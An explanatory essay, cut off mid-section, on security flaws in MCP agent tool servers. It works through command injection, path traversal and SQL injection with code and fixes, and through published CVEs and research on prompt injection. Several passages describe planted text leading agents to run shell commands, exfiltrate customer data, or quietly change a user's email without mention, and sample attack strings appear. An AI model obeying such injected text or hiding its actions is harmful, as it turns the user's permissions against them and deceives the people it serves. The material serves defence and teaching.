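# Are the flaws in agent tool servers new risks or ordinary software bugs?

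## What a tool server is and how text becomes a program's input

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use other software. The model can read a file, run a command or look up a record, then use the result to choose its next step. A tool server is a small program that offers a set of functions, called tools, and runs them when the agent calls them. Tool servers usually work over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic created and, according to IntuitionLabs, released in November 2024.

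Researchers who audit public tool servers mostly find kinds of flaws that programmers have known about for decades. They disagree about whether using these servers with agents makes those flaws worse or adds new risks. Much of the disagreement is about how text gets from its writer into a running program.

### The parts

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* divides the system into host, client and server. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that provides the tools. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so an editor that connects to a file server and to the error-tracking service Sentry runs two clients. For most purposes the host and client are one program, and the protocol's rules for clients apply to whoever builds the host.

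The model produces text and has no direct connection to any server. The host picks out the parts that are tool calls and has the client send them to the server as JSON-RPC messages, which are short structured texts that name a function and the values to run it with.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a developer writes a tool server with one tool, `check_site`, which tests whether a machine on the network responds. A user asks an agent to find out why the shop in support ticket 118 is down. The exchange below uses the messages in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification of this part of the protocol.

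1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which fixes the arguments that the tool takes and their types. Here the schema has one argument, `address`, of type string.
2. The host merges the tools from all its servers into one list and puts that list, descriptions included, in front of the model.
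3. The model, which has already opened the ticket with another tool, writes a call to `check_site` with the arguments `{"address": "shop.example.com"}`.
4. The host may show the call to the user and wait for approval.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request. The server takes the value of `address` and runs its code, which in this case starts the operating system's `ping` program.
6. The server returns the output as text. The host adds it to the model's context, meaning the text that the model has before it when it writes its next step.

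The specification's term for this arrangement is "model-controlled", which means the model can find and call tools without a person choosing them. In step 3 the model composes the argument from everything in its context, including the user's request, the ticket and the output of earlier tools. The `tools/call` message holds the tool's name, the arguments and some data about the client, but it has no field for where an argument came from.

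The July 2026 revision of the protocol sends more data along this route. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the maintainers removed the opening handshake and the sessions that older descriptions of MCP begin with. A server that must remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, which the model copies into its next call. The maintainers advise developers to treat the identifier only as a name and to check the caller's authorization on every call.

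### Where the server runs, and with whose permissions

A local server runs on the user's own machine. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* rules (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange lines of text. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client sends it each message as an HTTP POST request to a single web address (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A local server typically serves one client, while a remote server typically serves many.

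The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the client that started it. Those are usually the user's own privileges, so a note-taking server can open the user's source code, saved passwords and private keys unless someone has restricted its access. The guidance recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges, but does not require it.

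A remote server runs under its operator's account and acts for a user through whatever credentials it holds. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For remote servers that support it, the protocol recommends a standard flow in which the user grants the client access. It says local servers should take their credentials from the environment in which they start. A flaw in a local server puts one person's machine at risk, while a flaw in a remote server may put the operator's systems and every customer's data at risk.

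### Sources, sinks and four old weaknesses

Security analysts look for such flaws by tracing data through a program. A source is a point where data enters, and a sink is an operation where unsafe data can do harm, such as a database query or an operating system command. Data crosses a trust boundary when it passes from someone the program has no reason to trust into code that acts with real authority. The typical flaw is a path from a source, across a trust boundary, to a sink, with no adequate check on the way.

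In `check_site` the source is the `address` argument. If the developer builds the command by joining two strings, `"ping -c 1 " + address`, and gives the result to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, then `shop.example.com` works as intended. But with `shop.example.com; cat ~/.ssh/id_rsa`, the shell ends the first command at the semicolon and runs the rest as a second command, which prints the user's private key into the tool's output. A simple, long-known fix is to start `ping` directly, without a shell, and pass the address as a separate argument, so that the semicolon is treated as part of the address. The developer should also reject anything that does not look like an address, since a value that begins with a hyphen could still act as an option to `ping`.

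Four weaknesses of this family come up again and again in tool servers.

- Command injection happens when a program builds an operating-system command out of outside input and part of that input runs as a command of its own. The `check_site` line is an example.
- Path traversal happens when input that should name a file inside one folder leads the program to a file outside it. A tool that opens notes from `~/notes/` and accepts `../.ssh/id_rsa` as the name of a note has this flaw.
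- Server-side request forgery (SSRF) happens when a server fetches an address that an attacker chose and could not have reached directly, such as a machine behind a company firewall. On a cloud machine, a web-fetching tool that accepts `http://169.254.169.254/` may return the machine's own access credentials.
- SQL injection happens when a program pastes input into a database query and the database runs part of it as query logic. If a tool looks up customers by name this way, the name `x' OR '1'='1` can return all of them.

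MCP's security guidance covers server-side request forgery (SSRF) only in the opposite direction, where a malicious server gives a client internal addresses during login. For the web-fetching tool, developers must rely on the general duty to check inputs.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Nobody would type that semicolon into their own agent by accident, but someone else could supply it through prompt injection. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as text, and nothing reliably separates text that carries the user's authority from text the model should only work on. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, an email or a ticket without interacting with the model directly.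 Corgea, a code-security company, ties it to any workflow that has an agent "read untrusted content, then act". Prompt injection in a tool's description is called tool poisoning.

Ticket 118 could contain such text. If its writer gives the shop's address as `shop.example.com; cat ~/.ssh/id_rsa` and adds that support staff must test it exactly as written, a model that complies will copy the string into `address`, and the server will run it. The writer doesn't need an account on the user's machine or a connection to the tool server. But the attack works only if the model follows the text and the developer has written the unsafe line.

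Computer scientists call a program in the server's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 note by Norm Hardy, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to the system directory where it was kept, so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

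Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to determine which one applied to a given file name. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to act on their behalf. Course slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain why the obvious repairs fail. Refusing to write outside the user's directory would block a useful feature, and refusing that one file name would leave other sensitive files exposed.

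The slides' objections apply to tool servers as well. A good input check will stop the string with the semicolon because it is not a valid address, but the billing file's name was a valid file name. When an attacker's text leads an agent to call a delete tool on a real file that the user is allowed to delete, the argument is also valid in form, so checking its form will not help. MCP's security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a server that relays logins to an outside service under one shared identity and so lets an attacker exploit consent that the user gave earlier. Hardy's wider sense applies to tool arguments, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells code-scanning software, applies it to AI agents in general.

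### What the specification requires

The MCP specification divides responsibility for defence between server and host. It uses MUST for absolute requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The current revision dates from July 2026, and the target date for the next is 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog.

The specification requires that servers MUST "validate all tool inputs", and the same line appears in the Model Context Protocol (2024), the protocol's original revision. The requirement is broad and comes with little detail. The specification's examples of invalid input are a date in the wrong format and a value out of range. The input schema checks mainly types, so `shop.example.com; cat ~/.ssh/id_rsa` passes as a string. Some tools leave little to validate. For example, one of the specification's sample definitions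 is a tool named `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument is the SQL query to run and therefore a program by design. When a server rejects a value, the protocol has it return an error that the model can use to correct the call and try again.

The specification recommends user approval for tool calls but does not require it. There "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call, and clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending them and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The previous revision, the Model Context Protocol (2025), stated more firmly that users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". The firmest rule on consent is that a client offering one-click set-up of a local server MUST first show the exact command it will run and get the user's approval.

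A host can therefore run every call without asking the user and still conform to the protocol, but a server that skips validation violates it. Unattended agents are also planned for. Under a draft extension for file transfers, which the protocol's blog described in November 2026, the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file, or follows "agent policy" if no user is present. When the host does ask, the safeguard depends on the user reading the argument closely enough to notice a semicolon.

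### One faulty line, two ways to judge it

Researchers record flaws like the one in `check_site` in two public systems. The American non-profit MITRE publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of flaw. Injection into operating-system commands is CWE-78, path traversal is CWE-22, SQL injection is CWE-89 and SSRF is CWE-918. A CVE identifier, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, identifies one specific vulnerability in one product and often comes with a severity score. One type can cover many vulnerabilities, and GCVE's *CWE-78*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, counts 9,934 of that type.

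MITRE's *CWE-78* is classed among weaknesses that are "mostly independent of a resource or technology". By that standard, the line in `check_site` is the same flaw that programmers wrote into web forms in the 1990s, with the same repair. But the attacker's position also matters. According to the longer description, which the University of Bamberg's *CWE-78* reproduces for teaching, the weakness can become a vulnerability where the attacker has no direct access to the operating system, as in a web application, or where the flawed program has more privileges than the attacker. Someone who can already run commands on the machine with the program's privileges gains nothing by putting one in `address`.

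It is hard to pin down who can reach a flaw in a tool server. If only the laptop's owner can choose the address, the unsafe line of code is sloppy but nearly harmless. If a model fills in the address after reading support tickets, anyone who can file a ticket may be able to reach the same line, even though the code has not changed. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), in its paper on MCP security, separates traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from new ones. Where a given flaw belongs in that scheme depends on whether we classify risks by the type of faulty code or by who can reach it.

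## The case that these are ordinary software bugs

Some application-security researchers classify flaws in tool servers by the coding error that causes them, and so see little that is new. Kennedy (2026) makes this case in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, written for Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools. Kennedy reviewed vulnerabilities from MCP's first year and found command injection, server-side request forgery, path traversal, missing authentication and weak input checks, all well-documented types. Kennedy's recommended fixes are also familiar. A server should find a path's true location before comparing it with the permitted folder, escape or reject special characters before putting text into code, and require authentication even from programs on the same machine.

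How a company classifies such a flaw affects who works on it. If the company files it under AI risk, the work may go to people who study how models behave, but improving the model's behavior doesn't remove the unsafe line from the server. If the company files it as a bug, a programmer can repair it with a textbook method. Kennedy concludes that AI infrastructure needs "application security, not just model safety".

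The repair also works whether a malicious value comes from a person, a script or a model that has just read a planted instruction, because the server checks every argument as untrusted input. Kennedy therefore advises developers to treat language models' output as untrusted. By this reasoning, developers can fix the server without first solving prompt injection.

Kennedy grants that prompt injection gives attackers new routes to these flaws. Tenable's *AI Security*, from another security vendor, likewise describes classic web flaws returning in MCP servers while developers introduce new ones. Both sources defend the narrower claim that the old weaknesses are unchanged and can be fixed in the same ways. Both companies sell tools for finding this kind of bug, so they have a commercial interest in the diagnosis, but anyone can check it against code.

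### A branch name in a shell command

Suppose a developer wants an agent to review work in Git, the program that most software teams use to track versions of their code. A team keeps its finished code on a branch named `main` and unfinished work on other branches. The developer writes a tool, `show_changes`, that takes the name of a branch and returns the differences between it and `main`:

```python
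def show_changes(branch):
    command = "git diff main " + branch
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The fault is the same as in `check_site`. The developer joins two strings and, by setting `shell=True`, passes the result to a shell. The shell receives a single string, with no record of which characters the developer wrote and which came from the argument. It interprets special characters anywhere in that string before it starts Git, so a semicolon in the branch name has the same effect as in `check_site`.

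Putting double quotation marks around the branch name, many developers' first idea, keeps the shell from acting on the semicolon but not on `$(touch /tmp/proof)`. A Unix shell runs the command inside `$( )` and inserts its output, even within double quotation marks, so it would create the file `/tmp/proof` before starting Git. An attacker can also include a double quotation mark in the branch name to close the developer's pair early.

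The better repair is again to do without the shell, which in Python means passing the arguments as a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["git", "diff", "main", branch],
               capture_output=True, text=True)
```

Git now looks for a branch literally named `$(touch /tmp/proof)`, doesn't find one and reports an error. Python's *subprocess* manual recommends passing a list rather than a string for most uses. According to its security section, which aldwinaldwin (2019) copied into a thread on Python's bug tracker, *subprocess* never starts a shell unless the programmer asks for one, so special characters can be passed safely. With `shell=True`, the programmer is responsible for quoting every such character.

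The list keeps the arguments separate, but Git can still treat one of them as an option. Suppose the branch name is `--output=/home/ana/.bashrc`. It contains nothing that a shell would act on, and no shell is running. But the leading dash makes it an option, as it could with `ping`, and `--output` tells Git to write its result to a file. Git then overwrites Ana's shell settings with a list of code changes.

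Many command-line programs accept a bare `--` to mark the end of the options, and a developer might expect to put one before the branch name. In Git, that marker separates the names of versions from the names of files, so a branch name has to come before it. King (2019), in *--end-of-options marker*, described this problem on the Git mailing list and proposed a separate marker, `--end-of-options`, for scripts that handle untrusted names. Another message on the list shows that a failed command can still do damage, because one Git command empties the file named in `--output` before it checks for other missing arguments.

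The most dependable repair is an allow-list, a rule that describes the acceptable values and rejects the rest:

```python
BRANCH = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9._/-]*")

def show_changes(branch):
    if not BRANCH.fullmatch(branch):
        raise ValueError("not an accepted branch name")
    result = subprocess.run(["git", "diff", "main", branch, "--"],
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
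    return result.stdout
```

The pattern requires the value to start with a letter or digit, which blocks options, and allows only letters, digits, dots, underscores, slashes and hyphens after that. The closing `--` makes Git treat the value as a version, never as a file name. Git's rules for script writers call for removing that ambiguity. The pattern also rejects some legitimate names, such as `fix#118`, but the developer can widen it if the team uses them. A list of forbidden characters would be riskier because the developer would have to anticipate every dangerous one.

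Anthropic's own Git server let values that start with a dash act as Git options. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an advisory of 17 December 2025, reports that the server's `git_diff` and `git_checkout` functions passed arguments to Git unchecked, so a value such as `--output=/path/to/file` could overwrite any file that the server could write to. The maintainers' fix rejects values that start with a dash, then checks that the value refers to something that exists in the repository. The existence check alone would not be enough, because an attacker who can add branches could create one whose name is also an option. Git's ordinary command for creating branches refuses names that begin with a dash, but a lower-level command accepts them, as a developer explained on the Git mailing list.

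### Three published cases

The textbook account fits the three best-documented cases from 2025 in that each flaw has a standard number and a small fix, though some of the errors are harder to see than others.

The program mcp-remote connects hosts that are limited to local servers, as Claude Desktop once was, to remote ones. The software company JFrog disclosed a flaw in it (CVE-2025-6514) on 9 July 2025 and describes the full attack in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025). When a remote server requires a login, mcp-remote asks it for the address of the login page and opens that address in the user's browser. It does so with a package named `open`, which on Windows puts the address into a command for PowerShell, the Windows shell. PowerShell runs anything inside `$( )`, so a malicious server could run a command on the user's computer by putting it in the login address.

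The code first parsed the value as a web address, which turned each space into `%20` and broke any command that needed arguments. JFrog's researchers avoided the conversion by starting the address with an invented prefix, `a:`, which gave them full control of the command on Windows. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had little control over the arguments.

JFrog rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10. It affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the project's main maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed it in 0.1.16. OSV's *CVE-2025-6514*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, classifies it as CWE-78, the same type of flaw as the one in `check_site`. It is the most ordinary of the three cases because the attack happens during login and doesn't require a model. The flaw is also on the client's side of the connection, so it supports the claim that MCP software in general has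 ordinary bugs more than it supports the same claim about tool servers.

**Anthropic's filesystem server (CVE-2025-53110 and CVE-2025-53109).** This server lets an agent read and write files, but only inside folders that the user lists when starting it. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two errors that defeated this limit. The server treated a path as inside a permitted folder if it began with that folder's path. If the user permitted `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, the check also accepted `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a different folder beside it. Comparing the paths folder by folder, or requiring a slash after the permitted path, would have distinguished the two.

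The other error involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another place on the disk. The server's code found the link's real target and raised an "access denied" error if the target lay outside the permitted folders. But the handler that caught this error was meant for new files that did not exist yet. It checked only the folder that contained the link, which was permitted, and let the request through. Beber used a link to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that controls who may act as administrator on a Mac or Linux machine, to get the server to return the file's contents. Beber then wrote a file that macOS runs at the next login, which turned file access into code execution.

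Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix, version 2025.7.1, on 1 July. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) lists the prefix error as CWE-22, path traversal, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists the link error as CWE-59, which covers programs that follow links they should not. Beber's demonstration is less alarming than its outcome suggests, because the attacker was a low-privilege user who already had an account on the machine. That user created the link there and typed requests into a Claude session that ran with higher privileges. Older security work already covers attackers in that position.

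**Framelink Figma server (CVE-2025-53967).** This server, built by an independent developer team, lets coding agents read layouts from the design program Figma. It had more than 600,000 downloads, according to Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server*. The server fetched designs with an ordinary web request. If the request failed, as it may behind a company's network filter, the server retried by building a command for `curl`, a download program, and passing it to a shell. The developers had put the web address in double quotation marks, the same incomplete fix as in the worked example, and it failed for the same reason.

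OSV's *GHSA-gxw4-4fc5-9gr5* (2025) reproduces the attack with `$(id>/tmp/TEST1)` as the identifier of a design file. No such file exists, so Figma returns "not found", and that failure sends the server to the unsafe fallback. An attacker can therefore trigger the fallback without waiting for a network fault. The advisory demonstrates the bug through a chat with an agent and also through MCP Inspector, a testing tool in which a person fills in the argument by hand, so a tester can confirm the same bug without any AI.

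Imperva found that the server, when run over HTTP, accepted connections from the whole network, not only from the user's own computer. Attackers could reach it in two ways that are older than language models. Someone on the same public Wi-Fi could send it the malicious call directly, and a web page could do so through DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a machine on the user's side as part of the attacker's site.

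Imperva contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2025 and sent the full report on 16 July. A public code change exposed the details on 22 July. A partial fix followed on 13 August, and the complete one on 29 September in version 0.6.3. As in the worked example, the repair uses the function `execFile`, which takes the arguments as a list, and validates the input. Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting figma-developer-mcp package* (2025) credits a different researcher, Alessio Della Libera, so more than one person seems to have found the flaw. A third report, from the Zero Day Initiative (2025), reached the maintainers on 7 October, a week after the advisory was public, so it is poor evidence of independent discovery.

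### Earlier waves of software

Defenders of this view also argue from history. Whenever a new kind of software becomes popular, many people quickly write small programs for it, and the old mistakes come back. Early web scripts passed the contents of forms to a shell. Later, plug-ins for blogging systems such as WordPress pasted visitors' input into database queries. Tool servers are also multiplying quickly, with up to 1,021 new ones in a single week by Kennedy's figure, so defenders expect a burst of old flaws.

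The warnings about these flaws are old too, so an author whose tool server has one today has missed published advice. Murray (2010), in *subprocess.Popen documentation should contain a good warning about the security implications*, recorded that Python's manual gained a warning about `shell=True` in November 2010, fourteen years before Anthropic released MCP. King described the problem with dashes in 2019.

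The Git and filesystem servers are both reference implementations, which Anthropic's project offers partly as models for other developers. Kennedy points out that developers are meant to copy such code, and a mistake in it can spread to programs whose authors never knew it was there. Faulty sample scripts and tutorials spread mistakes in the same way in earlier decades, which strengthens the comparison with ordinary software bugs.

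However, the history of these flaws suggests that they do not fade as a technology matures. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert about SQL injection with the FBI (CISA, 2024) after attackers had used it against a file-transfer product, which affected thousands of organisations. By then the weakness had been public knowledge for two decades. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* on command injection, from July 2024, followed attacks on network equipment. Experience and warnings had not removed the flaws from established manufacturers' products, so there is little reason to expect that time alone will remove them from tool servers.

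The comparison is also qualitative. It shows that developers are repeating the same mistakes, but not whether they make them more often. Answering that would require counting flaws in, say, early WordPress plug-ins and in tool servers by the same method.

Tool server developers are also in a different situation from web developers. Anyone who put a form on a public website could know that strangers would fill it in, and web developers learned to distrust whatever the browser sent. A developer of a local tool server sees a program that one person starts on their own laptop, with arguments from that person's own assistant, so distrust comes less naturally. Kennedy traces the published flaws to the assumption that input from a model or from MCP components is safe, an assumption few web developers would now make about a form. The old fix still works, but developers have to recognise that they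 need it, and they can learn that from the web only if they see the model as the equivalent of an anonymous visitor.

### What review and scanners should catch

If these flaws are ordinary software bugs, ordinary quality control should remove most of the risk. In its alert on command injection, CISA advises developers to use built-in functions instead of shell commands where they can, and to pass arguments separately where they can't. It advises companies to review code, test it aggressively, and set their systems to refuse any code change that uses `shell=True` or hands a command to the system as a single string. Free tools already do part of this work. OpenStack's *subprocess_popen_with_shell_equals_true* documents a check in Bandit, a scanner for Python code, that looks for the setting used in the first version of `show_changes`.

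The published cases allow a rough test of that prediction. An automatic rule against shell commands would have caught the flaws in `show_changes` and, in a JavaScript version, the Figma server, where the unsafe call is visible in a single line. It would probably have found nothing in mcp-remote's own code, because the shell call was inside the `open` package. To catch that flaw, a scanner would have had to trace the login address into the package, or a reviewer would have had to check what the package does with an untrusted address. The rule would also have missed the flaw in Anthropic's Git server, which came from an option and involved no shell.

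The filesystem server is the hardest case for the prediction. It already checked paths and links, so a tool that looks for missing checks could easily have passed it. A careful reviewer might have noticed the prefix comparison, and a test with a neighbouring folder of a similar name would have exposed it. The mistake in the error handling is subtler, but a test with one link to a forbidden file would have caught it. Such tests are standard practice for any program that confines users to a folder. Scanners alone would have caught the plainest flaws, but the prediction holds for all of these cases only if "standard code review" includes deliberate attempts to break the program.

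If these flaws are ordinary software bugs, the published attack strings should fail once a server passes its arguments as a list and checks them against an allow-list, even when a planted instruction has completely fooled the model. A tester can check this by sending the strings by hand to the old and new versions, as in the Figma advisory. It would be evidence against this view if servers that passed such tests still caused serious harm through calls with valid arguments.

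## The case that agents make ordinary bugs more dangerous

Many security researchers accept that the bugs in tool servers are of familiar kinds but think that agents make them more dangerous. In their view, the unsafe line in `show_changes` is an ordinary mistake with an ordinary fix, but until someone fixes it, an agent exposes it to more people and lets them do more damage with it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, examined eight classic web weaknesses and concluded that the language model usually lets an attacker reach a flaw already in the software rather than creating a new one.

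An agent can change who can reach a bug, who writes the input that triggers it, whose permissions the harmful action uses, and which other tools the attacker can bring in. The developer's assumptions about all of these may have been correct until somebody connected the program to an agent.

### Who can reach the bug

Suppose Ana runs the first version of `show_changes`, the one with the shell call, as a local server on her laptop. The server has no network port, so if Ana chooses the branch names herself, no one else can attack her laptop this way.

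Now suppose Ana asks her agent to review a stranger's proposed changes to her open-source project. The agent reads the stranger's description of the work, the comments in the code and the name of the branch. If the description tells reviewers to start with a branch whose name contains a shell command, the model may copy that name into the `branch` argument, and Ana's server will then run the command. The stranger can do this without connecting to the server or knowing about Ana.

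The attack can even work without a planted instruction. Git forbids spaces and some punctuation in branch names but allows several characters that a shell acts on, so the stranger can put the harmful text in the name of a real branch. An agent that lists the proposed branches and calls `show_changes` on each one is only doing what Ana asked, so training the model to ignore instructions in other people's text would not help.

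Researchers at Snyk demonstrated a route of this kind into aws-mcp-server (CVE-2025-5277), a published tool server that runs commands for Amazon's cloud service. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's account, the attacker hides an instruction in a file in a code repository. A developer later brings that file into a coding assistant's context and asks for something harmless, such as a list of storage folders. The model adds the attacker's command to the end of the legitimate one, and the server runs both. The server's flaw is ordinary command injection, but servers like this often run on a developer's own machine, where an outsider would otherwise have no way to send them anything.

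Official scoring already takes this route into account. The security company Intruder reproduces the severity record for the `git_diff` flaw in Anthropic's Git server. The record classes the attack as coming over the network and requiring some user action, although people normally run that server locally.

An agent adds much less danger when a server is already open to the network, because anyone who can connect to the server can attack it directly. The internet company Akamai examined several database tool servers and found that one from Alibaba accepted connections on every network interface. Another vendor, StarTree, added an optional login to its server, which lowers the severity of a SQL injection flaw that remains in the code. An agent that reads only its user's own words also gives strangers no way to attack the server through it. Agents add the most danger when they are coding assistants,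 which combine local tools with files, issues and web pages that anyone may have written.

### Who writes the input

In a traditional injection attack, the attacker writes the harmful string and sends it. If a language model sits in between, the attacker can make a request in ordinary language and leave the model to write the string. Researchers were studying this in 2023, before MCP existed, in applications that ran code or database queries written by a model.

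One early example was in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such applications. Its LLMMathChain component answered maths questions by having a model turn each one into something a computer could evaluate. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes how a user can attack this kind of design by wording a question so that the model writes harmful code, which the application then runs. In its example, the code encrypts a connected database. The flaw in LLMMathChain is catalogued as CVE-2023-29374.

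In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a small job-advertising site with a LangChain chatbot that turned visitors' questions into SQL. When they asked it in plain English for everything in the table of users, the model wrote the query and the site returned the data. They then added rules to the prompt forbidding any change to the database, and got around them with a made-up record of the chatbot having already obeyed the same request.

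Their indirect attack is closer to what happens with tool servers. The researchers put instructions in the description field of a job advertisement. When another visitor asked the chatbot about the available jobs, the model read the advertisement, changed a named user's email address to the attacker's, and answered the visitor's question without mentioning the change. The attacker could then use the new address to take over the account.

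Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, showed that the problem went well beyond one toolkit. (RCE, or remote code execution, means an attacker running code on someone else's machine.) Their tool, LLMSmith, traces chains of function calls through a framework's source code, from the functions that app developers use to the ones that execute code. In 11 frameworks they found 20 flaws, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. They then tested 51 apps that might have inherited such flaws and broke into 17. They had picked apps that looked vulnerable, so this is not a rate for apps in general. They also stressed that the attacks consist entirely of natural language, so people with little knowledge of computer security could carry them out.

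When the model writes the harmful string, a filter on the input may miss it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on the DeepSeek chatbot in which the user sent a block of encoded text and asked the model to decode it. The decoded text was web-page code, which the site ran in the user's browser. A filter that searched the user's message for such code would have found none. A check just before the sink, like the allow-list in the repaired `show_changes`, still works because the string is in its final form by then.

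That defence is weaker when the argument is a program, such as an SQL query. The standard fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the query in advance and the database receives outside values separately. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that this is not enough if the model writes the query, because the attacker can then influence the part that was supposed to be fixed. They recommend limiting what any query can do, for instance with a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables and a parser that rejects destructive operations. These are established techniques, but they take more thought than replacing one faulty line of code.

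It's hard to say how many published flaws depend on a model in this way. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components and judged that only 41 required a model's participation to exploit. In 20 of these, the model generated code or an expression that the software ran. In 7 it generated a database query, and in another 7 it chose a tool or wrote the tool's arguments.

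The small number supports the view that AI software mostly has ordinary bugs. But it is a poor measure of whether agents make those bugs worse, because Ma and colleagues excluded bugs that an attacker can exploit directly and that an agent only makes easier to reach. Twenty-one of the 41 have the highest severity rating. Many of them allow code execution, which tends to score high whether or not a model is involved. The paper's abstract and results section are also inconsistent about how far these flaws exceed others in severity.

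### Whose permissions apply

When Ana chose the branch names herself, the bug gave her no power she didn't already have. The stranger has no rights on her laptop, but a command the stranger plants runs with Ana's rights. The server has become a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, though its code hasn't changed.

To isolate this effect, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a test concert-ticket site with an assistant whose only tool fetches web addresses. The site's administrative pages accept connections only from the machine they run on, which blocks customers but not the assistant's tool, because it runs on the same machine. When the researchers asked for those pages through the chat window, some models fetched private user records or deleted accounts, while others refused every time. In another version, the researchers hid the request in a concert review, disguised as a notice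 that the site's rules had changed, and an ordinary customer triggered it by asking what people thought of the show. The researchers deliberately left out any check on the addresses, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how often real sites are vulnerable to it.

The job-advertising site had the same weakness. Its chatbot used a database account that could read and change every table, whoever was asking. Pedro and colleagues tried telling the model which user was logged in and forbidding it to show anyone else's data, but a user could get around the rule by claiming to be somebody else. One of their remedies was to restrict the database account itself, so the limit no longer depended on the model.

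Web developers have also given database accounts more permissions than they needed, and the traditional fix there is also to restrict the account. Local tools are harder to restrict because users want them to have broad access. Ana installed `show_changes` so it could read her work, and an agent that couldn't open her files would be little use to her. That access was reasonable when only Ana gave the instructions.

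### A ticket that plants instructions

A model can use one server's result as input to another, so a bug in one server can become a way to misuse the others. In 2025, researchers reported two cases of this in Anthropic's reference servers.

The first was the SQLite server, which lets an agent work with a small database. According to *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, by the security company Trend Micro, the server was open to SQL injection. The paper illustrates the danger with a support desk where customers submit tickets through a web form and the SQLite server stores them. New tickets are "pending" until they pass a check for prompt injection. A support engineer or bot with wider access then handles those marked "open".

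The attacker submits a ticket whose text ends the intended database entry early and adds a second ticket, already marked "open". The second ticket contains instructions for whichever agent reads it, and it skips the check because of its status. When the support engineer's agent works through the open tickets, the model follows the instructions and uses the email tool, which has no bug, to send a file of customer data to the attacker.

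An ordinary SQL injection lets an attacker read, change or delete what is in the database. In Trend Micro's example, the attacker uses one to leave text that a more powerful agent will later trust. But even without the SQL flaw, the attacker could put the same instructions in an ordinary ticket and hope that they passed the check. At a support desk with no check, the attacker wouldn't need the flaw at all. The example is also a constructed scenario, with no report that anyone had carried out such an attack.

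Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic, which had archived the code on 29 May, replied that a flaw in an archived demonstration was out of scope, so it planned no patch. The code had always carried a notice that it was a reference implementation, not meant for production. But by then people had forked or copied it more than 5,000 times.

Trend Micro concluded that the flaw now exists inside thousands of agents, many of them probably in production. The number of forks (copies on a code-hosting site) can't establish that, because people make many forks they never run, and some developers repair theirs. The author of one fork, *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, announced a version in September 2025 that handles values separately and includes tests for SQL injection.

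There is better evidence for a sister project. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports a SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's Postgres server that let an attacker escape its read-only restriction. Anthropic deprecated the server in July, but the package was still getting 21,000 downloads a week in August. Some of those downloads are automated, but with that many, someone is very likely still using the package.

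Trend Micro suggests passing values separately from the query, blocking queries that contain a semicolon and allowing only known table names. But in the sample code, the tool still receives the query itself as an argument. If the model pastes a customer's words into that query and leaves the separate values empty, the database can again treat those words as commands.

### Three flaws and a file-writing tool

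The other case was Anthropic's Git server. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes two missing checks, in addition to the `git_diff` flaw that let an attacker overwrite files (CVE-2025-68144). Users could start the server with a setting meant to limit it to one repository, but the code never compared that setting with the path in each call, so a call could target any repository on the machine (CVE-2025-68145). And `git_init`, which turns a folder into a new repository, accepted any folder (CVE-2025-68143).

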